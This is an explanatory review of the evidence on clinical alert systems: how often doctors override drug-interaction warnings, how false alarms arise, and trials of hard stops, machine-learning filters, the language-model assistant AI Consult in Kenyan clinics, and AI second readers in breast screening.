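The rates also depend on how researchers count. Many count clicks in the pop-up window, so a doctor who dismisses a warning about warfarin but lowers the dose an hour later is counted as overriding the alert. Others search the patient's record for later changes. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that did both. Acceptance was 26%, 40% and 18% by clicks, but 41%, 66% and 47% by patient records. The second method overstates the alert's effect because it includes changes that the doctor would have made anyway.

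Many overrides are correct. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or may need them enough to justify the risk. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, most of which had experts judge a sample of overrides. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 63% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Experts within the same study usually agreed, but each study had its own criteria, which may explain part of the variation.

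Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers then reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% of those overrides appropriate. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as dangerously low blood pressure and heart damage. In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

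The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts are a poor guide to which overrides are safe. "Will monitor" is among the most common, but Slight and colleagues found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the doctor had given that reason.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that 1% of orders are dangerous, and that an alert system warns about 90% of the dangerous orders (90% sensitivity) and gives no warning for 90% of the safe ones (90% specificity). The results for 10,000 orders are below, with those for a system with 99% specificity for comparison.

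| | 90% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts (of 100 dangerous orders) | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts (of 9,900 safe orders) | 990 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 8% | 48% |
| Alerts a doctor must read to find one dangerous order | 12 | 2.1 |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds that an order is dangerous start at 1 to 99, and an alert from the first system multiplies them by 9, to 1 to 11. The alert is strong evidence, but the starting odds are so low that the order is still probably safe. Raising sensitivity to 99% only increases the share of alerts that are correct from 8% to 9%. Specificity matters far more, because false alarms come from safe orders, which make up 99% of the total.

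A doctor who knows nothing else about the patient should accept an alert from the first system only if missing a dangerous order is at least 11 times as bad as needlessly changing a safe one. For the second system, the ratio is 1.1. Ignoring the first system may be the right policy for minor interactions, but not for interactions that can kill, where it may be reasonable to check 12 alerts to find one dangerous order. Because risk is continuous, designers have to choose the level at which the software warns. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) points out that they have had little guidance on where to set this threshold beyond an assumption that users find missed dangers and false alarms equally bad.

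The override rate alone cannot show whether doctors are reading the alerts. A careful doctor who accepts every true alert and a careless one who chooses at random which alerts to accept could each override 990 of the first system's 1,080 alerts.

| | Careful doctor | Careless doctor, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 92% | 92% |
| Overrides that were appropriate | 100% | 92% |
| Dangerous orders changed (helpful switches) | 90 of 90 | 7.5 of 90 |
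| Safe orders changed (harmful switches) | 0 of 990 | 82.5 of 990 |

If 92% of alerts are false, a doctor who overrides alerts without reading them will still make appropriate overrides about 92% of the time. A high share of appropriate overrides is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless researchers also examine the alerts that doctors accepted.

According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. So of every 100 alerts, doctors wrongly override about 14 and accept 10. Even if they are right to accept all 10, they heed only 10 of the 24 alerts they should have heeded, or about 41%.

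### Learning to ignore alarms

People adjust to an alarm's reliability. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding coordination task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The students tended to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching.

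Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 25% makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. If missing a true alarm is very harmful, responding to all of them is better. The careless doctor in the example above was matching probabilities, and changed more than ten safe orders for each dangerous one.

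Smaller differences in reliability also affect whether people follow advice. In an experiment on salting icy roads, people followed a computer's advice less often when 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were, though the effect was moderate. Hussain and colleagues cite a 1997 plane crash in which control-tower staff had already disabled a minimum-altitude alarm because it gave so many false warnings.

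Alert fatigue, in the strict sense, is a lasting fall in appropriate responses caused by exposure to too many alerts. Researchers often use the term for overrides in general, but a doctor who ignores a useless alert has not necessarily lost the ability to notice a useful one. Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026) and found that only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

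The remedy depends on which alerts doctors override. Ray and colleagues argue that if doctors override every type at a similar rate, they may be fatigued, and fewer alerts could help. If they wrongly dismiss one type in particular, that alert may need to explain the danger more clearly, and showing it less often could leave patients unprotected.

They propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences such as workload. Nobody has yet validated this measure, and a single rate for all alerts could mislead. Suppose doctors using the first system initially change 70 of the 90 dangerous orders and 90 of the 990 safe ones, so they respond appropriately to 90% of alerts. If they later stop reading the alerts and override them all, the rate rises to 92%, even though appropriate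 responses to true alerts fall from 78% to zero. Researchers would have to calculate the rate separately for true and false alerts to detect that fall.

### Fewer alerts, tiers and pharmacists

A remedy would not have to achieve much to improve on current alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight studies, with 43,413 patients in total, that compared interaction alerts with similar care without them. Seven of the studies were randomised. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired change in prescribing, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval includes both a useful benefit and some harm.

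*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports more favourable results for prescribing alerts in general, with better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. But only 13 of those studies were randomised, and most of the 69 did not meet the review's quality criteria. Interaction alerts did worse than most other types, improving prescribing in only five of the ten studies that isolated their effect.

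The best trial evidence for choosing alerts more carefully comes from nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker and colleagues limited the units' interaction alerts to drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. The units switched to the new alerts in random order, and the trial included 9,887 patients. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff appropriately monitored more of the high-risk combinations they did give. But four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so the trial does not isolate the effect of removing unhelpful alerts.

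Software can also check facts about the patient before it interrupts the doctor. One team cut interrupting alerts about drugs that raise potassium by 93% by showing them only when a recent blood test had found a fairly high potassium level. The rate of dangerously high potassium did not change significantly. Checking the blood test made the alerts more specific without an obvious loss of sensitivity.

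Severity tiers keep more of the alerts but rank them, so that a system can, for example, interrupt doctors only for the most serious ones. In *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025), a review of interviews and surveys, general practitioners preferred clear colour codes for risk. AI Consult, a language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics, also grades its warnings with traffic-light colours. Doctors accept severe alerts more often than mild ones, but they might do so even without the labels, because severe interactions give them better reasons to change an order. A severity label also can't make a badly chosen alert useful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a study in which doctors overrode 87% of alerts in the highest tier. Over half of these alerts concerned combinations with the anti-nausea drug ondansetron that may disturb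 the heart's rhythm, and doctors overrode 96.5% of those.

Hussain and colleagues compared alert designs across 22 studies that had checked patient records for changes. Doctors accepted 39% of the advice when pop-ups interrupted them and 62% when it reached them in other ways. Neither sorting alerts into tiers nor requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding them appeared to increase acceptance. The only design that did was matching alerts to people's roles, typically by sending them to a pharmacist, who then decided whether to contact the doctor.

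Pharmacists can discard irrelevant warnings and explain the remaining ones. If a pharmacist removed 80% of the first system's false alerts and 10% of its true ones, true alerts would rise from 8% to 29% of those the doctor sees. But the comparison between designs was not randomised, and only four of the studies sent alerts to pharmacists. Those alerts were mostly about topics like antibiotics and doses for patients with kidney disease, and doctors may be more willing to take advice on these.

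Doctors may override a drug-interaction alert even after a pharmacist explains it. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to get a password from a pharmacist, and hear the reasons for the warning, before they could override an alert. They still overrode 65% of alerts. Since a careless click was not enough to override an alert, many overrides must be deliberate.

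Displays that do not require a response don't interrupt doctors. Doctors may tolerate them more easily than interrupting alerts, but can also miss them. All four studies of such displays in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found better prescribing, but none was randomised. Interrupting alerts improved prescribing in eight of the 12 randomised trials that used them.

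The wording and design of a prompt can matter too. In a randomised trial published in January 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, used behavioural science to redesign prompts that encourage primary care doctors to stop or reduce risky drugs for older patients. Consultant360 reports that the prompts significantly increased how often doctors did so, though the trial took place at a single academic centre.

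### A trial of blocking the order

A hard stop prevents an order from going through. In a 2010 trial, Strom and colleagues tested a slightly weaker version at two Philadelphia hospitals run by Penn Medicine, a university health system. The trial covered the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which Strom called "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter" in a Penn Medicine statement. The software blocked orders for the combination unless the clinician deliberately took an inconvenient extra step.

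Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe how researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to the new alert or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. Clinicians who received the alert read that the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could get past the alert by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

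The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of 148 equivalent orders under usual practice. The ten-minute window may have missed changes that followed a later call from the pharmacist, but the difference is still very large. It was greatest in the first three months and then shrank steadily, but some of it remained when the trial ended.

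The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early because of four patients in the hard-stop group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two had warfarin delayed, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or blood clot caused by these delays. The board had at first questioned the trial because it thought the alert was so certain to work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

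If clinicians would have dropped the order after 13.5% of the hard-stop alerts anyway, blocking the order changed the outcome of about 85 more alerts. Four of the hard-stop alerts led to known delays in treatment that patients needed. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many the interaction harmed. The trial shows that hard stops make clinicians change their orders, but not how many of those changes helped patients.

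Although the interaction was real, some patients still needed both drugs. About 300 patients a year at the hospitals continued to receive the combination, sometimes for good reasons such as treatment for HIV. An alert can correctly identify an interaction even when a patient should receive both drugs, and a hard stop makes it harder for doctors to override the alert in those cases.

### Filtering alerts with machine learning

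Machine learning could make alerts more specific by predicting which ones matter for which patients. In an analysis of about 3.5 million medication alerts, a model set to keep 99% of the relevant ones could have cut the total by 54%. The share of alerts that were relevant would have roughly doubled, from about 9% (inferred from the other figures) to 19%, but doctors would still have had to dismiss about four in five.

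Another approach replaces the fixed rules with machine learning. MedAware, a commercial system, uses it to look for likely prescribing errors. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old rule-based system, and that its alerts were five times as clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is probably a rate per alert, in which case the total number of changed prescriptions fell by about 92%. Whether patients were safer depends on how many of the changes that were no longer made would have been worthwhile.

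MedAware can also find problems that the older rules miss. In a study at two academic medical centres in Boston, it generated 10,668 alerts, 68% of which the existing system would not have produced. Reviewers who checked a random sample against patients' records judged about 80% clinically valid. That share is much higher than in the earlier examples, but it doesn't account for dangerous orders that neither system caught.

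Few studies have tested such systems in ordinary care. Graafsma, Murphy and van de Garde (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, found ten studies of AI for improving hospital alerts. Only two had put the alerts into use, and none had tested its model at an outside institution. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, tested a machine-learning system called MedGuard on outpatient prescriptions, but without a control group. A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, still describes the evidence for machine-learning filters as coming from single-site feasibility studies. Accurate predictions may not be enough to reduce patients' risk. One health system's alerts identified patients at high risk of a drug-induced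 heart-rhythm disturbance but did not reduce that risk.

A filter also needs examples of useful and useless alerts, and the easiest to collect are records of which alerts doctors accepted and dismissed. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that training on these responses can perpetuate poor decisions. In one of the outpatient studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts, and experts judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. A filter trained to predict those overrides would learn to hide many alerts that doctors should have heeded.

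*AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (VUMC News, 2024) describes how Siru Liu and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained a model on two years of responses to alerts, then analysed why it predicted that doctors would dismiss particular ones. They used the results to suggest changes to the alert rules. Clinicians can examine a proposed rule and reject it if it would hide a real danger, which is much harder when a filter removes alerts one at a time without telling them.

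Filters can also use evidence about the patient. The 2026 allergy study identifies false allergy alerts by searching medical records for signs that the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. Past tolerance is evidence about whether the patient is allergic, whereas a doctor's earlier override may show only that the doctor was in a hurry.

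## AI Consult, an assistant that warns clinicians in Kenyan clinics

Drug-interaction software checks orders against a preset list of dangers, but a language model can read a clinician's whole note, including the free text, and comment on the diagnosis, tests and treatment together. In February 2024, Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, a tool that does this. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

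Penda had already built fixed rules into its electronic records, in the form of decision trees for some common conditions (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Within a year, and with the help of other quality programmes, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. But the rules covered only a small part of what clinical officers see in a day.

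### Advice on request

In the first version, clinicians clicked a button to send their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and chose what kind of feedback they wanted. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Korom and colleagues put usage at about 60%. Clinicians tended to ask about complex cases and skip the tool when a case looked familiar, so it missed many of the patients whose clinicians were confident but wrong. Obong'o and colleagues recommended that future tools not depend on clinicians asking for help.

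Even when clinicians asked for the tool's advice, they changed nothing in response in 62% of visits. This figure comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), in which Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024, comparing the notes before and after the advice. The reviewers saw a safety risk in 547 of the original notes, and clinicians removed or reduced it after the advice in 118 of these (22%). The tool made 115 harmful recommendations, and 67 of them (58%) appeared in the final notes.

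On these figures, clinicians were more likely to act on the advice when it was wrong. But not all of the 67 were harmful switches. The researchers checked the most serious cases and found that, in many of them, the advice supported a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already written down, so the clinician hadn't changed their mind. The true rate of harmful switches was probably well below 58%.

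### Deciding when to interrupt

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. Each time the model checks the notes, it returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. They can then leave the plan as it is, so red is milder than the hard stop in the Philadelphia trial.

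In two published cases, a warning from AI Consult gave the clinician something to check. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and very small red cells. AI Consult warned that the diagnosis did not account for these results, and the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought that a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

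Timing was a difficult design problem. Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Penda decided to run the check whenever the clinician leaves one of five important fields, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medications. The warning then arrives while the plan is still easy to change, but not so early that the model is commenting on unfinished notes.

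In testing, Penda found an early fault that let one red alert lead to another in a loop. If an alert about an earlier step appeared while the clinician was still typing in the notes field, the software treated the click acknowledging it as a sign that the notes were finished too. It then sent the half-written text to the model, which could flag whatever was missing with another red alert. Penda fixed this by stopping acknowledgements from triggering a new check.

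The prompt sets the threshold for each colour, mainly through definitions and worked examples of red, yellow and green cases. Penda included examples to make sure missing vital signs would produce a red alert. It loosened the standard for patient histories because alerts were interrupting clinicians over details that were reasonable to want but that they did not normally record. After launch, it also had to stop warnings about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics do not routinely take. These adjustments were meant to prevent alert fatigue, and a clinic can make them by editing the prompt, without retraining a model.

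Smaller details mattered too. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited after each step in case a warning was coming. When the tool went live, many simultaneous requests slowed it down, and engineers had to rework it to answer in under three seconds on average.

### The 2025 rollout

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the others, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received. The study reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, and scores of 1 or 2 counted as errors. OpenAI funded the study, and OpenAI and Penda employees were among its authors.

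The first month was a trial period, and the main results come from the seven weeks after it. The error rates below are calculated from the reported reductions.

| Type of error | Rate without the tool | Rate with it | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
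| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

During the first month, clinicians with the tool left 35% to 40% of visits "in red", meaning the last check of at least one part of the visit was still red. Clinicians who never saw the colours left a similar share in red. Some alerts were slow or did not appear reliably, and some clinicians did not realise how serious red was. Others wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

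Penda then began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers showed each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The clinicians who had ignored the most alerts improved at first but slipped back towards the end. The study cannot separate the effects of the coaching, the technical repairs and simple practice, because they all happened at around the same time.

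Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which at least one part was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool was teaching clinicians to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid red alerts, without necessarily changing the care they gave. Ratings by two OpenAI models showed larger reductions in treatment errors than physicians' ratings did, of 22% and 19%. The researchers acknowledge that the larger reductions could be an effect of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

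The colours partly predicted errors in treatment and diagnosis, but not in tests. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For diagnosis the figures were 46%, 35% and 21%. Compared with the average visit, the odds of an error were roughly double when the check was red and roughly half when it was green. Red was usually right about treatment largely because physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits. For tests, they found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the colour.

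Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond. Penda's safety reports included two deaths in which the model had produced several red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always show up, and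 it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

### A trial that followed patients

A larger test of patient outcomes began four days after the rollout ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and being harmed by problems such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know a patient's group decided which events counted as treatment failure.

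Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool before adjustment, but 23% lower after it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two figures can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. The invented example below shows how this imbalance can reverse a result.

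| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 36 of 1,200 (3%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 6 of 800 (0.75%) | 14 of 1,400 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 42 of 2,000 (2.1%) | 38 of 2,000 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks harmful overall because more of its patients came from the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's analysis accounted for differences between clinics and between officers, so it gives a fairer comparison than the raw rates. The reversal most likely came from the uneven spread of patients across clinics, though differences between officers may have contributed.

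The adjusted result is still inconclusive, because it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Deaths and hospital admissions were similar, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group, and reviewers did not attribute any of them to the tool.

### How clinicians responded to red alerts

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%), neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. This is a much better response than most drug-interaction alerts get, although "partly" could mean anything from a minor edit to a new treatment.

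The panel also judged clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice, rating 284 justified and 716 (72%) unjustified. Clinicians ignored only 232 warnings, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who followed the advice at least in part. Few of these can be cases of following bad advice, since so little of the advice was bad. The panel may have thought that clinicians who followed good advice only partly should have followed all of it, but the paper gives no criteria for the judgment. Without those criteria, the 72% figure can't be used to measure under-reliance.

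The review also provides little evidence about over-reliance, since 42 pieces of unsafe advice are too few to show how well clinicians reject it. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being useful. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong.

### Why better notes did not lead to clearly better outcomes

The panel also compared notes from 2,000 visits in the trial. In the AI group, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. There are several possible reasons why this difference did not show up in the patients' health.

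One possible explanation is that the trial was too small. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Suppose every failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of these errors, as in the 2025 study. If the prevented errors were as likely to cause failure as the rest, failures would fall from 2% to about 1.74%. A standard formula, with the trial's own allowance for clustering, gives a sample of roughly 130,000 patients to detect this reliably. Bilal Mateen, a trial co-author, gave NPR a similar figure of about 139,000 for detecting a meaningful difference. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a benefit of the size expected from the earlier study.

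The outcome could also miss real improvements. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, and treating anaemia or high blood pressure may take more than 14 days to make a noticeable difference. Measures based on whether patients seek more care can also make bad prescribing look good. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

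The comparison between the groups may also have been too weak. The trial added no incentives for using the tool, whereas the 2025 study found its largest effects on diagnosis and treatment after Penda began coaching clinicians. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. Some in the control group had probably used an earlier version of the tool.

A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. The physicians who rated the notes could not examine the patients, so a clinician could get a better rating for the same treatment by writing down more of what they had done. The trial found no significant difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. But spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

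A study in Nigeria tested this explanation directly. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had 21 community health workers at two clinics write a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and revise the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, of which 491 had properly randomised ratings.

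The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, just as the reviewers in Kenya had preferred notes written with AI Consult. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results showed that, after the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

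Because the researchers had each health worker's first plan, they could also see which advice was followed. The model averaged 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, and the health workers were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the ones that moved their plan closer to the physician's. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and these health workers had a different tool and were seeing many patients they would normally have referred. Still, asking them to use their own judgment did little to help them choose good advice over bad.

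Part of the problem was that the model had only the health worker's notes to work from. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

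## AI second readings of mammograms and tissue slides

AI Consult could use only what the clinician had written down. In breast screening and pathology, an AI can examine the same images as the doctor and detect something the doctor missed. It can give its reading before the doctor makes a first judgment, or afterward and only where the two disagree.

### The safety net in German breast screening

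In Germany's screening programme for women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists independently read each set of mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. PRAIM, a study of a commercial AI system called Vara MG, covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). At least one of the two radiologists used the AI system for 260,739 of these women.

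The software labels the least suspicious examinations as normal before the radiologist opens them. It also has a "safety net" that appears only after the radiologist has reached a judgment. If the radiologist calls an examination unsuspicious but the AI's score is above a high threshold, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. The radiologist can accept or reject the suggestion.

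| Safety net in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI score above the threshold | 3,959 (1.5%) |
| Alert shown, because a radiologist had called the examination unsuspicious | 2,233 (0.9%) |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Alert accepted and woman recalled | 541 |
| Alert accepted and cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, much higher than the share of drug-interaction alerts that doctors accept. They had better reason to accept them, since about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, while only about six in every 1,000 women screened had a cancer detected. Accepting an alert also didn't commit them to recalling the woman, and only half of the accepted alerts ended in a recall.

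Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, but the other radiologist may have spotted some of them, because the published count does not show how many had already raised suspicion. In 61 of the cases, the abnormal cells were still confined to the milk ducts. Some growths of this kind never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

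It is not yet known whether radiologists accepted the right alerts. They rejected 1,156, and it will take two or three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 19% had cancer. If the rate was also 19% among the rejected alerts, radiologists accepted 48% of both the correct and the false alerts, which is no better than choosing at random. If it was 5%, they accepted 78% of the correct alerts and 44% of the false ones.

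PRAIM was also an observational study. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see whether the AI had labelled it normal before choosing. Some used the AI software to read the examinations labelled normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better zoom and made it easier to discuss suspicious cases with colleagues. This moved cancers into the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues show that a gap of five percentage points in how often radiologists used the AI could by itself create a 13.6% difference in detection rates.

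The researchers therefore adjusted the results for the AI's label and for which radiologists had read the images. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women with it (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3). Before adjustment, the difference in detection was smaller (6.4 with the AI and 6.0 without it), and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 compared with 38.4). The results held up in several checks, but they depend heavily on the adjustment. They also don't separate the effects of the safety net from those of the normal labels. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study and employs three of its authors.

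### Sending disagreements to another reader

In GEMINI, a British study of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area, the original readers did not see the AI's opinion (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Two people read each mammogram as usual, and a third decided when they disagreed. If the readers decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended a recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the case and saw the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

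This happened for 1,345 women, or 12.4%. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. They reviewed 122 cases per extra cancer, compared with 11 alerts per cancer in PRAIM. GEMINI used a much lower threshold for disagreement, and its cases had already passed every human check. With a stricter threshold, the AI would have sent 896 cases for review and missed only one of the 11 cancers.

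The readers settled 63% of the cases within 30 seconds, including three of the 11 cancers. In just over half of the cases they dismissed, they saw no notable change from the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not examined. This is a good reason to overrule an advisor, because the readers had relevant evidence that it lacked. But de Vries and colleagues do not yet have the follow-up data to show how many of the women whose cases were dismissed had cancer.

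In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres, with more than three years of follow-up. They replaced the second human reader with an AI system made by Google. Twenty-two human readers, working in pairs, then settled the cases that each centre's rules sent for a further decision, and they could see the AI's opinion.

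The pairs overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, or 74%. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had missed the cancer in 80 of these women, and it was found either through symptoms before the next screening or at that screening three years later. A second opinion from an AI could help most with these missed cancers.

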